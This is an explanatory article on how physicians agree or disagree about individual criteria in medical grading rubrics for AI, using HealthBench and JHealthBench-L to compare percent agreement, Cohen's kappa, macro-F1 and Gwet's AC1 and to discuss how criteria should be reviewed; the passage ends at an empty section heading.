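# Physician agreement with individual criteria in medical grading rubrics for AI

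## Rubrics, criteria and the two kinds of physician agreement

A medical grading rubric is a list of short statements, called criteria, that physicians write to score an AI system's answer to a health question. Each criterion describes one thing an answer may do, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and carries a number of points. A grader decides which criteria the answer meets and adds up the points. Developers use the totals to compare language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). They now also use the totals as rewards when training models, as Farrow, Li and colleagues note in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). A criterion that most physicians would reject can therefore affect both a model's ranking and its behavior.

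Many earlier tests of medical AI used multiple-choice questions, often from doctors' exams, which come with an answer key. By 2025 those tests had little left to measure. Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, observed that models were scoring close to 100% on them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Open questions have no answer key. If a clinician writes that a patient's bleeding won't stop, someone has to decide what a good reply contains, and for most criteria a single physician decides. There are two ways to ask whether other physicians would have decided the same way, and most published figures cover only one.

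### From criteria to a score

A grader, which may be a physician or a language model (a "model grader"), reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, then returns a verdict of "met" or "not met", with no partial credit. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of the HealthBench benchmark, reproduces the instructions that HealthBench gives its model grader. Under these instructions, an answer must satisfy every requirement in a criterion, but it need not include every item that follows "such as", "for example" or "including", because those items are only illustrations.

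Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. The grader marks one of these "met" if the answer contains the fault, regardless of the answer's overall quality, so a good answer gets "not met" on every negative criterion.

The score is the sum of the points for all met criteria, divided by the sum of the positive points on offer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{i:\;p_i>0} p_i}$$

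where $p_i$ is the number of points on criterion $i$. In HealthBench $p_i$ runs from −10 to +10 and is never zero. Negative points appear only in the numerator. An answer that does everything right and nothing wrong scores exactly 1, and avoiding a fault earns nothing.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their company's test of its own clinical assistant. The user is treating a haemophilia patient with a large joint bleed. The team has already given factor replacement, an infusion of the clotting protein the patient lacks, but blood pressure is still dropping and the swelling is getting worse. The assistant recommended fluids and more factor replacement but did not tell the user to call for help.

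| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user in the first two sentences to call for help | +10 | Not met | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Met | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Met | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose | +8 | Not met | 0 |

The answer earned a total of −3 points, and the positive criteria are worth 25, so the score is −3/25, or −0.12. If the answer had opened with an instruction to call the rapid response team, it would have earned 10 points on the first criterion and lost none on the second, for a score of 17/25, or 0.68. Omitting that one sentence lowers the score by 0.80 because the first criterion awards points for including it and the second deducts points for leaving it out.

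The fourth verdict is more debatable. The assistant discussed dosing and advised adjusting it to the patient's measured factor levels, but gave no figure. A more lenient grader who accepted that as specific enough would have added 8 points and raised the score from −0.12 to 0.20. When a rubric has only a few criteria, one disputed verdict can change the score substantially.

The grader scores a model on a whole benchmark by averaging its scores over conversations. Sources differ slightly on when to clip scores to the range from 0 to 1. According to Hisada and colleagues, and to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, single answers can keep negative scores and only the final average is clipped. Ravichandran and colleagues give pseudocode that clips each answer's score before averaging. Two answers scored −0.12 and 0.68 average 0.28 if only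 the average is clipped, and 0.34 if each answer is clipped first. Clipping each answer also hides some disagreement between graders. If one grader gives an answer −0.12 and another, who saw no mention of fluids, gives it −0.40, both scores become 0.

### HealthBench and its two sorts of criteria

Most of the evidence on physician agreement comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 unique criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, Fierce Healthcare reported. The conversations imitate exchanges between an AI model and either a layperson or a health worker. Each ends with a user message, which the model under test answers. Most are synthetic rather than records of real consultations. Models generated a large share of them, and others came from people trying to make models fail.

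Criteria cover more than medical correctness. HealthBench sorts them into five groups, and Inspect Evals gives the shares as completeness (39%), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). Judging whether a criterion is right can therefore mean judging whether it reflects good medicine or whether it reflects how one should talk to a frightened patient, and physicians have fewer shared standards for the second.

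*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports in its comparison of benchmarks that the median conversation has 11 criteria and that the grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI probably wanted a model to do the grading because one pass through the benchmark requires about 57,000 verdicts, and each new model tested needs a fresh pass.

Those verdicts fall on two kinds of criteria. A consensus criterion is one of 34 general statements that physicians prepared in advance for use across many conversations. According to Farrow and colleagues, a consensus criterion was attached to a conversation only if at least two thirds of the clinicians consulted agreed that it was relevant. One consensus criterion, as Ravichandran and colleagues word it, requires an emergency referral to appear early and clearly, which would suit a heart attack, a stroke or a bad asthma attack equally well. A conversation-specific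 criterion is written by a physician for a single conversation and can name a drug, a dose or a laboratory value. For example, "Mentions fluid resuscitation" is useful for the bleeding patient but in almost no other conversation.

Conversation-specific criteria make up most of the benchmark. Farrow and colleagues counted every entry in every rubric and found 49,184 conversation-specific entries (85.9%) and 8,053 consensus entries (14.1%). The total, 57,237, exceeds the 48,562 unique criteria mostly because they counted each consensus criterion once for every conversation it appears in, about 237 on average. OpenAI also offers a subset for people who want to use only the consensus criteria. It covers the 3,671 conversations that have at least one such criterion with positive points.

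### Accepting a criterion and applying it

In one HealthBench conversation, a breastfeeding mother with postpartum depression asks whether there is a better time to take her antidepressant, sertraline, so that she feels less groggy. One criterion gives 7 points to an answer that suggests splitting or skipping a dose if fatigue is building up.

Physicians can agree about a rubric criterion in two ways. A second physician endorses the criterion if they judge it medically right and worth grading. Two physicians show grading agreement if they give the same verdict on whether an answer meets the criterion. Physicians can endorse a criterion but disagree about whether an answer meets it, or agree about the answer without endorsing the criterion.

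Physicians disagreed over whether to endorse this criterion when Hisada and colleagues adapted the rubric for Japan. The first physician to work on it left it in place, but a later reviewer wanted its points made negative because stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse. The final version deducts 10 points for advice that earns 7 in HealthBench. HealthBench's own physicians also seem to have been divided, since another criterion in the original rubric deducts 10 points for much the same advice when the answer does not send the user to her psychiatrist first.

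If these physicians graded an answer that said, "On days when the tiredness builds up, you could skip a dose," they should all mark the criterion as met, even those who think the advice is dangerous, because the answer clearly does what the criterion describes. Grading agreement would then be perfect even though some of the graders consider the criterion harmful.

For the reverse case, suppose that everybody accepts the Japanese correction and wants to penalise advice to split the dose. The answer now reads, "Some people divide their dose; ask your psychiatrist whether that would suit you." One physician thinks this suggests split dosing and marks the fault as present. Another thinks it only refers the patient to the psychiatrist and marks the fault as absent. They agree about the medicine but interpret the criterion differently, so the answer gains or loses 10 points depending on who grades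 it.

The two judgments may well influence each other. A physician who thinks a criterion is wrong might apply it reluctantly, or read a borderline answer in whatever way does the least harm. But a form that offers only "met" and "not met" gives the physician no place to record the objection, so a high rate of matching verdicts is poor evidence that graders approve of the criteria. Physicians can also approve of a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Hisada and colleagues asked pairs of physicians both questions. Both physicians approved 93.6% of the criteria, which a specialist had already revised, but their verdicts matched on only 75.6% of the items they graded.

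Physicians can also accept a criterion but disagree about how many points it should be worth. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain in *GAPS* that HealthBench has no transparent rationale for its point values.

### What HealthBench's agreement data leave out

OpenAI published physician verdicts alongside HealthBench so that researchers could compare a model grader with human graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the 262 physicians. Each is either "met" or "not met" on one of the 34 consensus criteria.

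These data, collected after the criteria were chosen, cannot show how many physicians would endorse a criterion as written. The consensus criteria did have to pass a two-thirds vote on relevance before entering a rubric, but that vote only decided which criteria to include. It established that physicians thought the criteria belonged there. Inspect Evals describes the consensus subset as focusing on behaviours with "strong physician agreement", which a reader could easily take to mean that physicians grade those behaviours alike.

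The data also contain nothing on the conversation-specific criteria, which are 85.9% of all entries. It is probably unsafe to assume that physicians would agree about them to the same degree. Endorsement is likely to be lower, since these criteria did not have to pass a vote. Grading agreement might be higher, because it is easier to check whether an answer mentions fluids than whether a referral came early and clearly enough. Farrow and colleagues have some indirect evidence for higher grading agreement. They ran three model graders over the same HealthBench answers, and any two of the models gave matching verdicts on 88% to 91% of conversation-specific criteria, against 71% to 82% of consensus criteria. The same experiment with physicians could come out differently.

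The sertraline criterion is among the majority for which physician agreement was not measured. More verdicts on the 34 consensus criteria would not have revealed the dispute about it, and even verdicts on the criterion itself might have been uniform. The dispute was revealed only because a physician was allowed to change the points.

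## Choosing a statistic for agreement

Endorsement and grading agreement both come down to pairs of yes-or-no judgments, so the results for two physicians fit into four cells, labelled here for grading:

| | Physician B: met | Physician B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician A: met** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Physician A: not met** | $c$ | $d$ |

Here $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are shares of all the items judged, so they add up to 1. An agreement statistic reduces them to a single number, and different statistics can give very different impressions of the same table. For example, one set of Japanese reviews had 93.7% agreement but a kappa of about zero.

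### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Borgohain and Mariathas report that in HealthBench's grading data, 77.0% of verdicts were "met" and physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 graded items (an item is one answer paired with one criterion). We can reconstruct the two-by-two agreement table from these figures if we assume that every item had two graders and that both said "met" equally often. Some items had as many as five graders, but the average was 2.06, so assuming two has little effect on the result. Half of the split items go into each disagreement cell, and the other two cells follow by subtraction.

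| HealthBench grading, % of items (calculated) | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 65.75 | 11.25 | 77.0 |
| **A: not met** | 11.25 | 11.75 | 23.0 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match:

$$p_o = a + d$$

Raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two physicians agree, is 77.5% for HealthBench. It is the easiest statistic to understand, but it combines agreement on "met" with agreement on "not met" and is determined mostly by the more common verdict. A second physician agrees with 85% of "met" verdicts but only 51% of "not met" verdicts. The gap was much wider in *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, where agreement averaged 0.97 on the absence of a finding and 0.25 on its presence.

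Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that two graders would produce if each handed out verdicts at random while keeping their own overall rate of "met". If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are those rates, the agreement expected by chance is

$$p_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. For HealthBench, $p_e = 0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 0.646$, so $\kappa = (0.775 - 0.646)/(1 - 0.646) = 0.36$. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items, compared with the 35.4% expected from random verdicts, and kappa is the proportional reduction of 36%.

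Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two people judged every item, but in HealthBench the graders change from item to item. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend using one average rate of "met" for all graders in that design, which gives Scott's pi for two graders and Fleiss' kappa for more. The result differs from Cohen's kappa only when some graders are more lenient than others, so the two are the same in the table above, which assumes equal rates.

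### Macro-F1

HealthBench itself reports macro-F1. An F1 score normally compares a system's predictions with the right answers, but swapping the two graders leaves the formula unchanged, so it also works when neither grader counts as right. There is one score per verdict:

$$F1_{\text{met}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad F1_{\text{not met}} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two:

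$$\text{macro-F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}\right)$$

The reconstructed HealthBench table gives F1 scores of 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.68. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) computed the physicians' macro-F1 directly from a random sample of 3,000 graded examples and got nearly the same value, 0.681.

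Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" with equal weight, so the more common verdict can't dominate the result. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) made it the primary measure for this reason, since answers there missed more criteria than they met. But the average hides the gap between the two scores, and 0.68 looks better than it is because chance agreement already gives about 0.5. If two graders independently say "met" at random on a share $p$ of items, their expected F1 is $p$ for "met" and $1-p$ for "not met", which average to 0.5 for any $p$.

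In fact, whenever two graders say "met" equally often, a little algebra gives

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}$$

The published Japanese figures fit this formula. Hisada and colleagues report a kappa of 0.512 and a macro-F1 of 0.756 for the 911 items whose text was identical for both physicians, and 0.488 and 0.744 for all 977 items with two verdicts. They followed HealthBench's scoring code, which enters each pair of physicians in both orders and so makes the two rates equal. Macro-F1 therefore adds almost nothing when a paper already reports kappa. Separate F1 scores for the two classes would be much more informative.

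### Why kappa depends on the share of "met"

The Japanese physicians who graded answers for JHealthBench-L agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. About 48.2% of the final verdicts on a slightly larger set of 997 items were "met". The table below uses that share, so it is approximate, but it reproduces the published kappa of 0.51 and macro-F1 of 0.756.

| JHealthBench-L grading, % of items (calculated) | B: met | B: not met | Total |
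|---|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 36.0 | 12.2 | 48.2 |
| **A: not met** | 12.2 | 39.6 | 51.8 |

Raw agreement among the Japanese physicians is two points lower than in HealthBench, but kappa is higher (0.51 versus 0.36) because less agreement is expected by chance. Their verdicts were split almost evenly, so random grading would produce only 50% agreement, compared with 65% in HealthBench, where 77% of verdicts were "met".

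Kappa depends on how many answers deserve "met" as well as on the graders' accuracy, so this does not show that the Japanese physicians were the better graders. Suppose two physicians each give the right verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of items, no matter how many answers deserve "met". If half of them deserve it, kappa is 0.64. If 95% deserve it, kappa is 0.25, though both physicians are still right 90% of the time. The share of "met" depends partly on the models that wrote the answers, so kappa on a benchmark could fall simply because newer models meet more criteria.

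A similar divergence between agreement and kappa occurs in real grading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five language models were correct. Mean agreement across the five models was 84.1%, and mean kappa was 0.61. The two statistics diverged most for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, small models whose answers were correct only 13.6% and 16.6% of the time. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem becomes evident when about 60% of items fall in one category, which is well below the share for these two models. In HealthBench, the share is 77%.

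Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to know. Vanbelle and colleagues connect kappa with reliability, meaning how well a measurement distinguishes the items in a particular population. If nearly every answer meets a criterion, there are few real differences between answers, and a few errors can obscure them. A low kappa is therefore a reason to suspect that the graders may not pick out the same failures, but it is a poor guide to how often a second physician would give the same verdict, which percent agreement measures.

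The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) also measures reliability, and is the usual choice when physicians rate on a scale, for instance when they say how many points a criterion should carry. It is roughly the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. Borgohain and Mariathas quote an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians from another medical evaluation. This means that real differences between the items accounted for roughly 43% of the variation in ratings, not that the clinicians agreed 43% of the time. Like kappa, an ICC falls when the items are all very similar.

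### Gwet's AC1

Some medical benchmarks avoid kappa because of its behaviour on skewed verdicts. *LiveMedBench* (2026) and Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, both use Gwet's AC1 instead. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, where $\pi$ is the average share of "met" across the two graders:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

AC1's chance term is 0.5 when verdicts are evenly split and shrinks towards zero as they become more uneven, so AC1 stays high where kappa falls sharply. The calculated AC1 is 0.51 for the Japanese grading, the same as kappa, and 0.65 for HealthBench, where kappa is 0.36.

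Statisticians disagree about whether that is an improvement. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, computed kappa and ten other coefficients for every possible two-by-two table of up to 68 observations, more than a million tables. They concluded that kappa is problematic in unbalanced tables and that AC1 and a coefficient called G are the best choices. But their benchmark was G, which is just percent agreement rescaled ($2p_o - 1$), so coefficients that stay close to percent agreement were likely to do well.

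Vanbelle and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that AC1 subtracts the wrong quantity. $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is how often two random graders would *disagree*. If both say "met" at random 97% of the time, they agree on about 94% of items, but AC1 subtracts only about 6%. AC1 also changes with skew. For the two imaginary physicians who are right 90% of the time, it rises from 0.64 to 0.76 as the share of answers that deserve "met" goes from 50% to 95%. The criticism seems right for rubric work, where the rare verdict is often the one that matters, because AC1 can be high even when physicians almost never agree on which answers failed.

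AC1 values from one benchmark are not directly comparable with kappa values from another. MedRealMM reports an AC1 of 0.81 to 0.83 between physicians and model graders, and much of the gap between those values and a kappa of 0.36 or 0.51 could come from the difference in formulas.

### When reviewers approve nearly everything

The third table covers endorsement in JHealthBench-L, where both reviewers marked 955 of the 1,020 revised criteria "no issue". Raw agreement was 93.7%, or 956 criteria, so they also agreed that one criterion needed fixing. Only one reviewer flagged each of the other 64, which the table divides evenly between the two reviewers.

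| JHealthBench-L endorsement, number of criteria (calculated) | B: no issue | B: flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: no issue** | 955 | 32 | 987 |
| **A: flagged** | 32 | 1 | 33 |

About 97% of all the reviewers' labels were "no issue", and Hisada and colleagues describe the resulting kappa as near zero. The table makes it easy to see why. If each reviewer had flagged 33 criteria by drawing lots, they would be expected to coincide on $33 \times 33 / 1020$, or about one. They coincided on one. (The reviewers could choose between a minor and a major fix. If raw agreement counted those as different labels, the published totals allow up to three shared flags, which would raise kappa only to about 0.06.)

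Here are all three data sets together. An asterisk marks a value calculated from published figures.

| | HealthBench grading | JHealthBench-L grading | JHealthBench-L endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share "met" or "no issue" | 77.0% | 48.2% | 97%* |
| Percent agreement | 77.5%* | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36* | 0.51 | 0.00* |
| F1, "met" or "no issue" | 0.85* | 0.75* | 0.97* |
| F1, "not met" or "flagged" | 0.51* | 0.76* | 0.03* |
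| Macro-F1 | 0.68* | 0.756 | 0.50* |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.65* | 0.51* | 0.93* |

AC1 for endorsement is close to perfect, but kappa is at chance level. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes an extreme form of this pattern, in which all the agreement is in a single cell and kappa can be negative while AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

Kappa depends on whether reviewers single out the same criteria, so the near-zero value does not show that the criteria are bad. A rubric with no faults would also give a kappa near zero if each reviewer occasionally objected out of taste or inattention. Conversely, if two reviewers both rejected the same 510 criteria and accepted the other 510, kappa would be 1 even though both found half of the rubric unacceptable. The 955 joint approvals are the evidence that physicians accepted the Japanese criteria. Hisada and colleagues interpret the figures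 similarly, as support for the quality of the revised criteria rather than as a measure of the reviewers' reliability.

But the 93.7% agreement does not show that the reviewers detect the same faults, either. Nearly all of it comes from criteria that neither reviewer objected to. When one reviewer flagged a criterion, the other flagged it too about 3% of the time. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have agreed with a careful colleague on 987 of the 1,020 criteria, or 96.8%, which is higher than the agreement between the actual reviewers. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about three language models that labelled the same answers. In one category, the models matched often because they nearly always answered "false", but their low kappa showed that they did not agree on which answers to flag.

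The counts don't show why the reviewers' objections overlapped so little. Most objections may have been matters of preference, or each reviewer may have caught real faults that the other missed, in which case there are probably more that both missed. Distinguishing between these explanations requires reading the objections.

### What to report

The table with all four counts is the most useful thing a study can publish, because readers can then compute whichever statistic they prefer without reconstructing cells from percentages. If more than two physicians judged each item, the study should also report how it combined their judgments, usually by averaging over every pair of physicians.

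Studies should report the share of "met" ratings for each grader as well as overall, because average agreement across all pairs can hide a single unusual grader. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classified 20 fetal heart rate recordings as normal or abnormal, and pairs of them agreed on 73% of recordings on average. One obstetrician called 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others called 30% to 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, average agreement was 88%.

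A study should report at least two statistics, chosen so that one can be high while the other is low. Percent agreement and kappa are a good pair, as are the two F1 scores reported separately. Kappa and macro-F1 are not, because of the formula above.

Verbal labels such as "substantial" are best left out. They usually come from a scale that Landis and Koch devised for kappa in 1977, but researchers often apply it to other statistics. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters agreed on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions, with a kappa of 0.63 ("substantial") and an AC1 of 0.885 ("almost perfect"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1.

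Every statistic also needs a confidence interval. The ordinary formulas make the interval too narrow for rubric data because they wrongly assume that items are independent. A dozen criteria may apply to one answer in a conversation, and if that answer is vague, the physicians may well disagree on several of them at once. For the Japanese grading, the ordinary formula gives 75.6% plus or minus 2.8 points. If disagreements within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1 (an assumed value), the margin would be about 4 points.

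A simple remedy is to resample whole conversations, as Hisada and colleagues did for their intervals. Each repetition randomly draws as many conversations as the original data contains, with replacement, keeps all their criteria, and recalculates the statistic. The middle 95% of the results from 2,000 repetitions form the interval. This method can also do better than the standard formula when agreement is above about 0.90, as it is for the Japanese endorsements. However, it cannot make an estimate that depends on one shared flag reliable, so the F1 of 0.03 should be read only as "very low."

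HealthBench's grading data have a second source of dependence, because the same 34 criteria recur across thousands of conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagree more when a criterion is wordier or an answer is longer. Both effects lost statistical significance once the analysis accounted for items that shared a criterion.

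## Asking physicians whether a criterion is right

Researchers measure endorsement by showing physicians criteria that someone else wrote and recording their objections. The approval rate depends heavily on which questions the physicians are asked. In one audit of 272 criteria, two experts both passed 98.9% on medical validity alone, but only 67% on all four questions they answered.

### Setting up the review

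Reviewing a whole benchmark usually takes too much physician time. Hisada and colleagues allotted each reviewer 15 minutes per conversation in JHealthBench-L. At that rate, reviewing all 5,000 HealthBench conversations twice would take 2,500 physician-hours. A random sample takes much less time. If about 90% of criteria are acceptable, estimating that share to within 3 percentage points requires about 384 criteria if objections are independent, or about 770 if objections within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1. At 11 criteria per conversation, 770 criteria is 70 conversations, which would take 35 physician-hours to review twice.

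Sampling whole rubrics is better than sampling single criteria, because reviewers can only notice that two criteria duplicate or contradict each other if they see both. The sample should also be random, because if organisers pick conversations that look troublesome, the approval rate will apply only to those conversations.

Reviewers should not know who wrote a criterion. A physician may hesitate to correct a specialist, or may be harsher on text they believe a model wrote. Blinding matters even more when the organisers hope for a particular result. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether criteria proposed by all three language models were better than criteria from one model. Their reviewers saw only the medical question and an unlabelled list of criteria. Reviewers who also saw the reference answer might have been tempted to approve whatever it contained.

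"Is this criterion right?" combines several judgments, so the form should separate them. Zhu and colleagues asked four yes-or-no questions:

- Medical validity: would rewarding this be medically correct, safe and not misleading for the question at hand?
- Atomicity: does it express one requirement that a grader can judge on its own?
- Clinical relevance: would meeting it materially improve the answer?
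- Non-redundancy: does it add something that the other criteria on the list don't cover?

Separate answers about each kind of problem are useful because the problems need different fixes. A medically wrong criterion has to be corrected or dropped, while one that contains two requirements only needs to be split.

A yes or no answer may not be enough to judge whether a criterion is valid. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, a software agent compares each criterion with a fixed collection of medical sources, and physicians then review its findings. The agent distinguishes criteria with insufficient evidence from criteria whose evidence does not apply to the patient in the case. For example, a dose that is right for most adults might be wrong for someone with kidney failure.

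A HealthBench review would also need to ask whether each criterion's points are right. The ConRub-Med criteria all had equal, positive weight, so the review only had to ask whether an answer deserved a reward for meeting them. In HealthBench, physicians may object only to a criterion's points, as with the sertraline criterion.

Reviewers should submit their answers before seeing anyone else's, because they may adopt a colleague's objection or read less carefully after seeing a colleague's approval. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of how models weigh competing values in clinical decisions, used a sequential review instead. One physician approved, edited or rejected each model-written case, and a case entered the benchmark only if a second physician also approved it. This is a reasonable way to produce clean cases, but it can't show how often two physicians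 would independently raise the same objection.

Adjudication is the last step, and it is needed only if someone intends to use the criteria. Zhu and colleagues wanted only to compare two sets of criteria, so they left disagreements unresolved. Organisers who adjudicate should keep the original labels, because disagreement can't be measured from the final ones.

### Reviewing revised criteria in JHealthBench-L

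Before the two-physician review of JHealthBench-L, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated HealthBench conversations and criteria into Japanese. Hisada and colleagues then kept only conversations with patients or other laypeople and chose 300 candidates. Physicians worked through 80 of these, and the researchers later dropped one because it asked for a translation from English into French, which left 79.

GPT-5.5 then used web search to draft a version of each criterion for Japan, citing Japanese sources. For example, it replaced Brazil's ambulance numbers with Japan's 119. The model could not change any points. One of five specialists compared the original, the plain translation and the draft, and chose the wording. The specialists could also delete criteria or change points. They adopted the draft for 80.7% of criteria and the plain translation for 14.5%, and rewrote 4.4% themselves.

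Two physicians who had not prepared the case then reviewed it independently, without knowing where each criterion's wording came from. They marked each criterion "no issue", "minor fix", "major fix" or "confirm deletion", which gave one overall judgment per criterion, compared with four from the ConRub-Med reviewers. They also graded an AI answer against the criteria in the same sitting. A group of the paper's authors, centred on its physicians, later settled the objections. The whole process was planned to take 80 physician-hours, and the physicians' fees cost about 860,000 yen.

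Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the 1,020 criteria, and they rarely flagged the same one. The released labels include 28 "minor fix" and 40 "major fix" flags. These 68 flags cover 65 criteria, so both reviewers flagged at most three of the same criteria.

A single reviewer would therefore have found only about half of the 65. With so little overlap between the two reviewers, the 65 flags can't be treated as a complete list. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and the same method can estimate the total number of faulty criteria, including those both reviewers missed. Multiplying the two reviewers' flags and dividing by the overlap gives $34 \times 34 / 3$, or about 385. If the overlap was one, the estimate is 1,156, which is more criteria than the reviewers saw. These estimates are unreliable because the method assumes that every flag marks a real fault and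 that all faults are equally easy to spot, and neither is likely.

The adjudicators seem to have found more to change than the reviewers flagged. The reviewers raised 68 flags, but 74 criteria got their final wording during the review or the adjudication, so at least six changed without a flag. Some of those edits may just have made a criterion consistent with the ones around it.

The 93.6% endorsement rate covers criteria that a specialist had already screened, correcting or deleting the ones they disliked. HealthBench's original criteria would probably have done worse. At least one reviewer flagged 14.1% of the plain translations (21 of 149), which are closest to HealthBench's own text, compared with 5.0% of the adopted drafts (41 of 825). Poor adaptation to Japan explains little of this gap. Only five criteria in the whole set still contained foreign assumptions, and even if all five were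 plain translations, the other 16 flagged translations would make up 10.7% of that group. Hisada and colleagues also trace about a third of the flagged items to faults in HealthBench itself.

Even so, 14.1% is a poor estimate for HealthBench as a whole. The plain translations had already passed one check, because a specialist had preferred them to a draft. The researchers also chose conversations partly by how much adaptation each seemed to need, and left out all conversations with health professionals.

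### Four questions in ConRub-Med

Zhu and colleagues audited criteria that no human had revised. They drew 24 questions at random from RaR-Medicine, a collection of medical questions for training models, and were able to compare matched lists for 17 of them. Each of these 17 questions had eight criteria from the three-model method and eight from a single model, or 272 in total. Two "medical experts", who may not have been physicians, reviewed the criteria.

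The counts in this table are calculated from the published pass rates and agreement figures.

| Question | Expert A rejected | Expert B rejected | Both rejected | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.496 |
| Clinical relevance | 19 | 20 | 10 | 0.930 | 0.475 |
| Atomicity | 39 | 34 | 23 | 0.901 | 0.573 |
| Non-redundancy | 9 | 22 | 6 | 0.930 | 0.357 |
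| At least one of the four | 60 | 66 | 37 | 0.809 | 0.463 |

The kappa of 0.496 for medical validity depends on only three criteria. Each expert rejected two, and they had one in common. Kappa would have been 1 if they had rejected the same two, and about zero if they had rejected four different ones. The raw agreement of 0.993 and the three rejected criteria are more informative than the kappa.

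Both experts passed 269 of the 272 criteria on medical validity but only 183 on all four questions. Most of their objections were about how the criteria were built or whether they were worth having, and a review that asked only about medical correctness would have missed nearly all of these. The near-perfect validity is less impressive because the models could draw on reference material for the question when they wrote the criteria. It is therefore weak evidence about criteria that physicians write from their own judgment.

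The experts' objections overlapped much more than those of the Japanese reviewers. One or both experts rejected 50 criteria for atomicity, and both rejected 23 of them, whereas the Japanese reviewers agreed on at most three of 65. The experts may have agreed more because they were asked more specific questions. But the Japanese specialists had probably also removed the obvious faults beforehand, leaving faults that one physician notices and another doesn't. Separating these explanations would require a study that asked reviewers both forms of the question about the same criteria.

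The comparison is more convincing because the experts did not know which method had produced each list. Both experts rated 99.3% of the three-model criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the single-model criteria.

### How OpenAI reviewed its criteria

The two-thirds vote on HealthBench's consensus criteria covered only one of these four questions, relevance, but some researchers assume it established more. *RubricsTree* (2026), which trains a health assistant on conversations from the consensus subset, calls the criteria "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters". Physicians split on 22.5% of the graded items that used these criteria, so they are clearly not unambiguous. Borgohain and Mariathas also found only 30 different texts among the 34 criteria.

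OpenAI used a more thorough process for HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 tasks based on clinicians' chats with AI. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide summary of the work, describes three phases. A physician creates the conversation and writes the rubric, an independent physician reviews the task's realism, difficulty and rubric quality, and a final adjudication confirms that the task is accurate and relevant. At least three physicians adjudicate each task.

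This is closer to a full endorsement review, but the summary gives no approval rate for individual criteria. OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidate tasks (3.5%), which can't be used as that approval rate because the selection deliberately favoured difficult tasks. OpenAI could have dropped a task for being too easy even if every criterion in its rubric was sound.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, instead compares the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with published guidance. About 86% of the criteria concerning clinical facts or decisions had direct support in a guideline or similar document, whereas large studies find that actual care follows guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. The paper suggests that physicians given an abstract grading task may rely on documents rather than convey all that they know.

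The two percentages measure different things, and a doctor can know a guideline yet fail to follow it on a busy day. But the worry applies to physicians who review criteria as well as those who write them. A reviewer could approve a criterion because it matches the guideline, even if they would have treated their own patient differently.

### Approving a criterion and writing one

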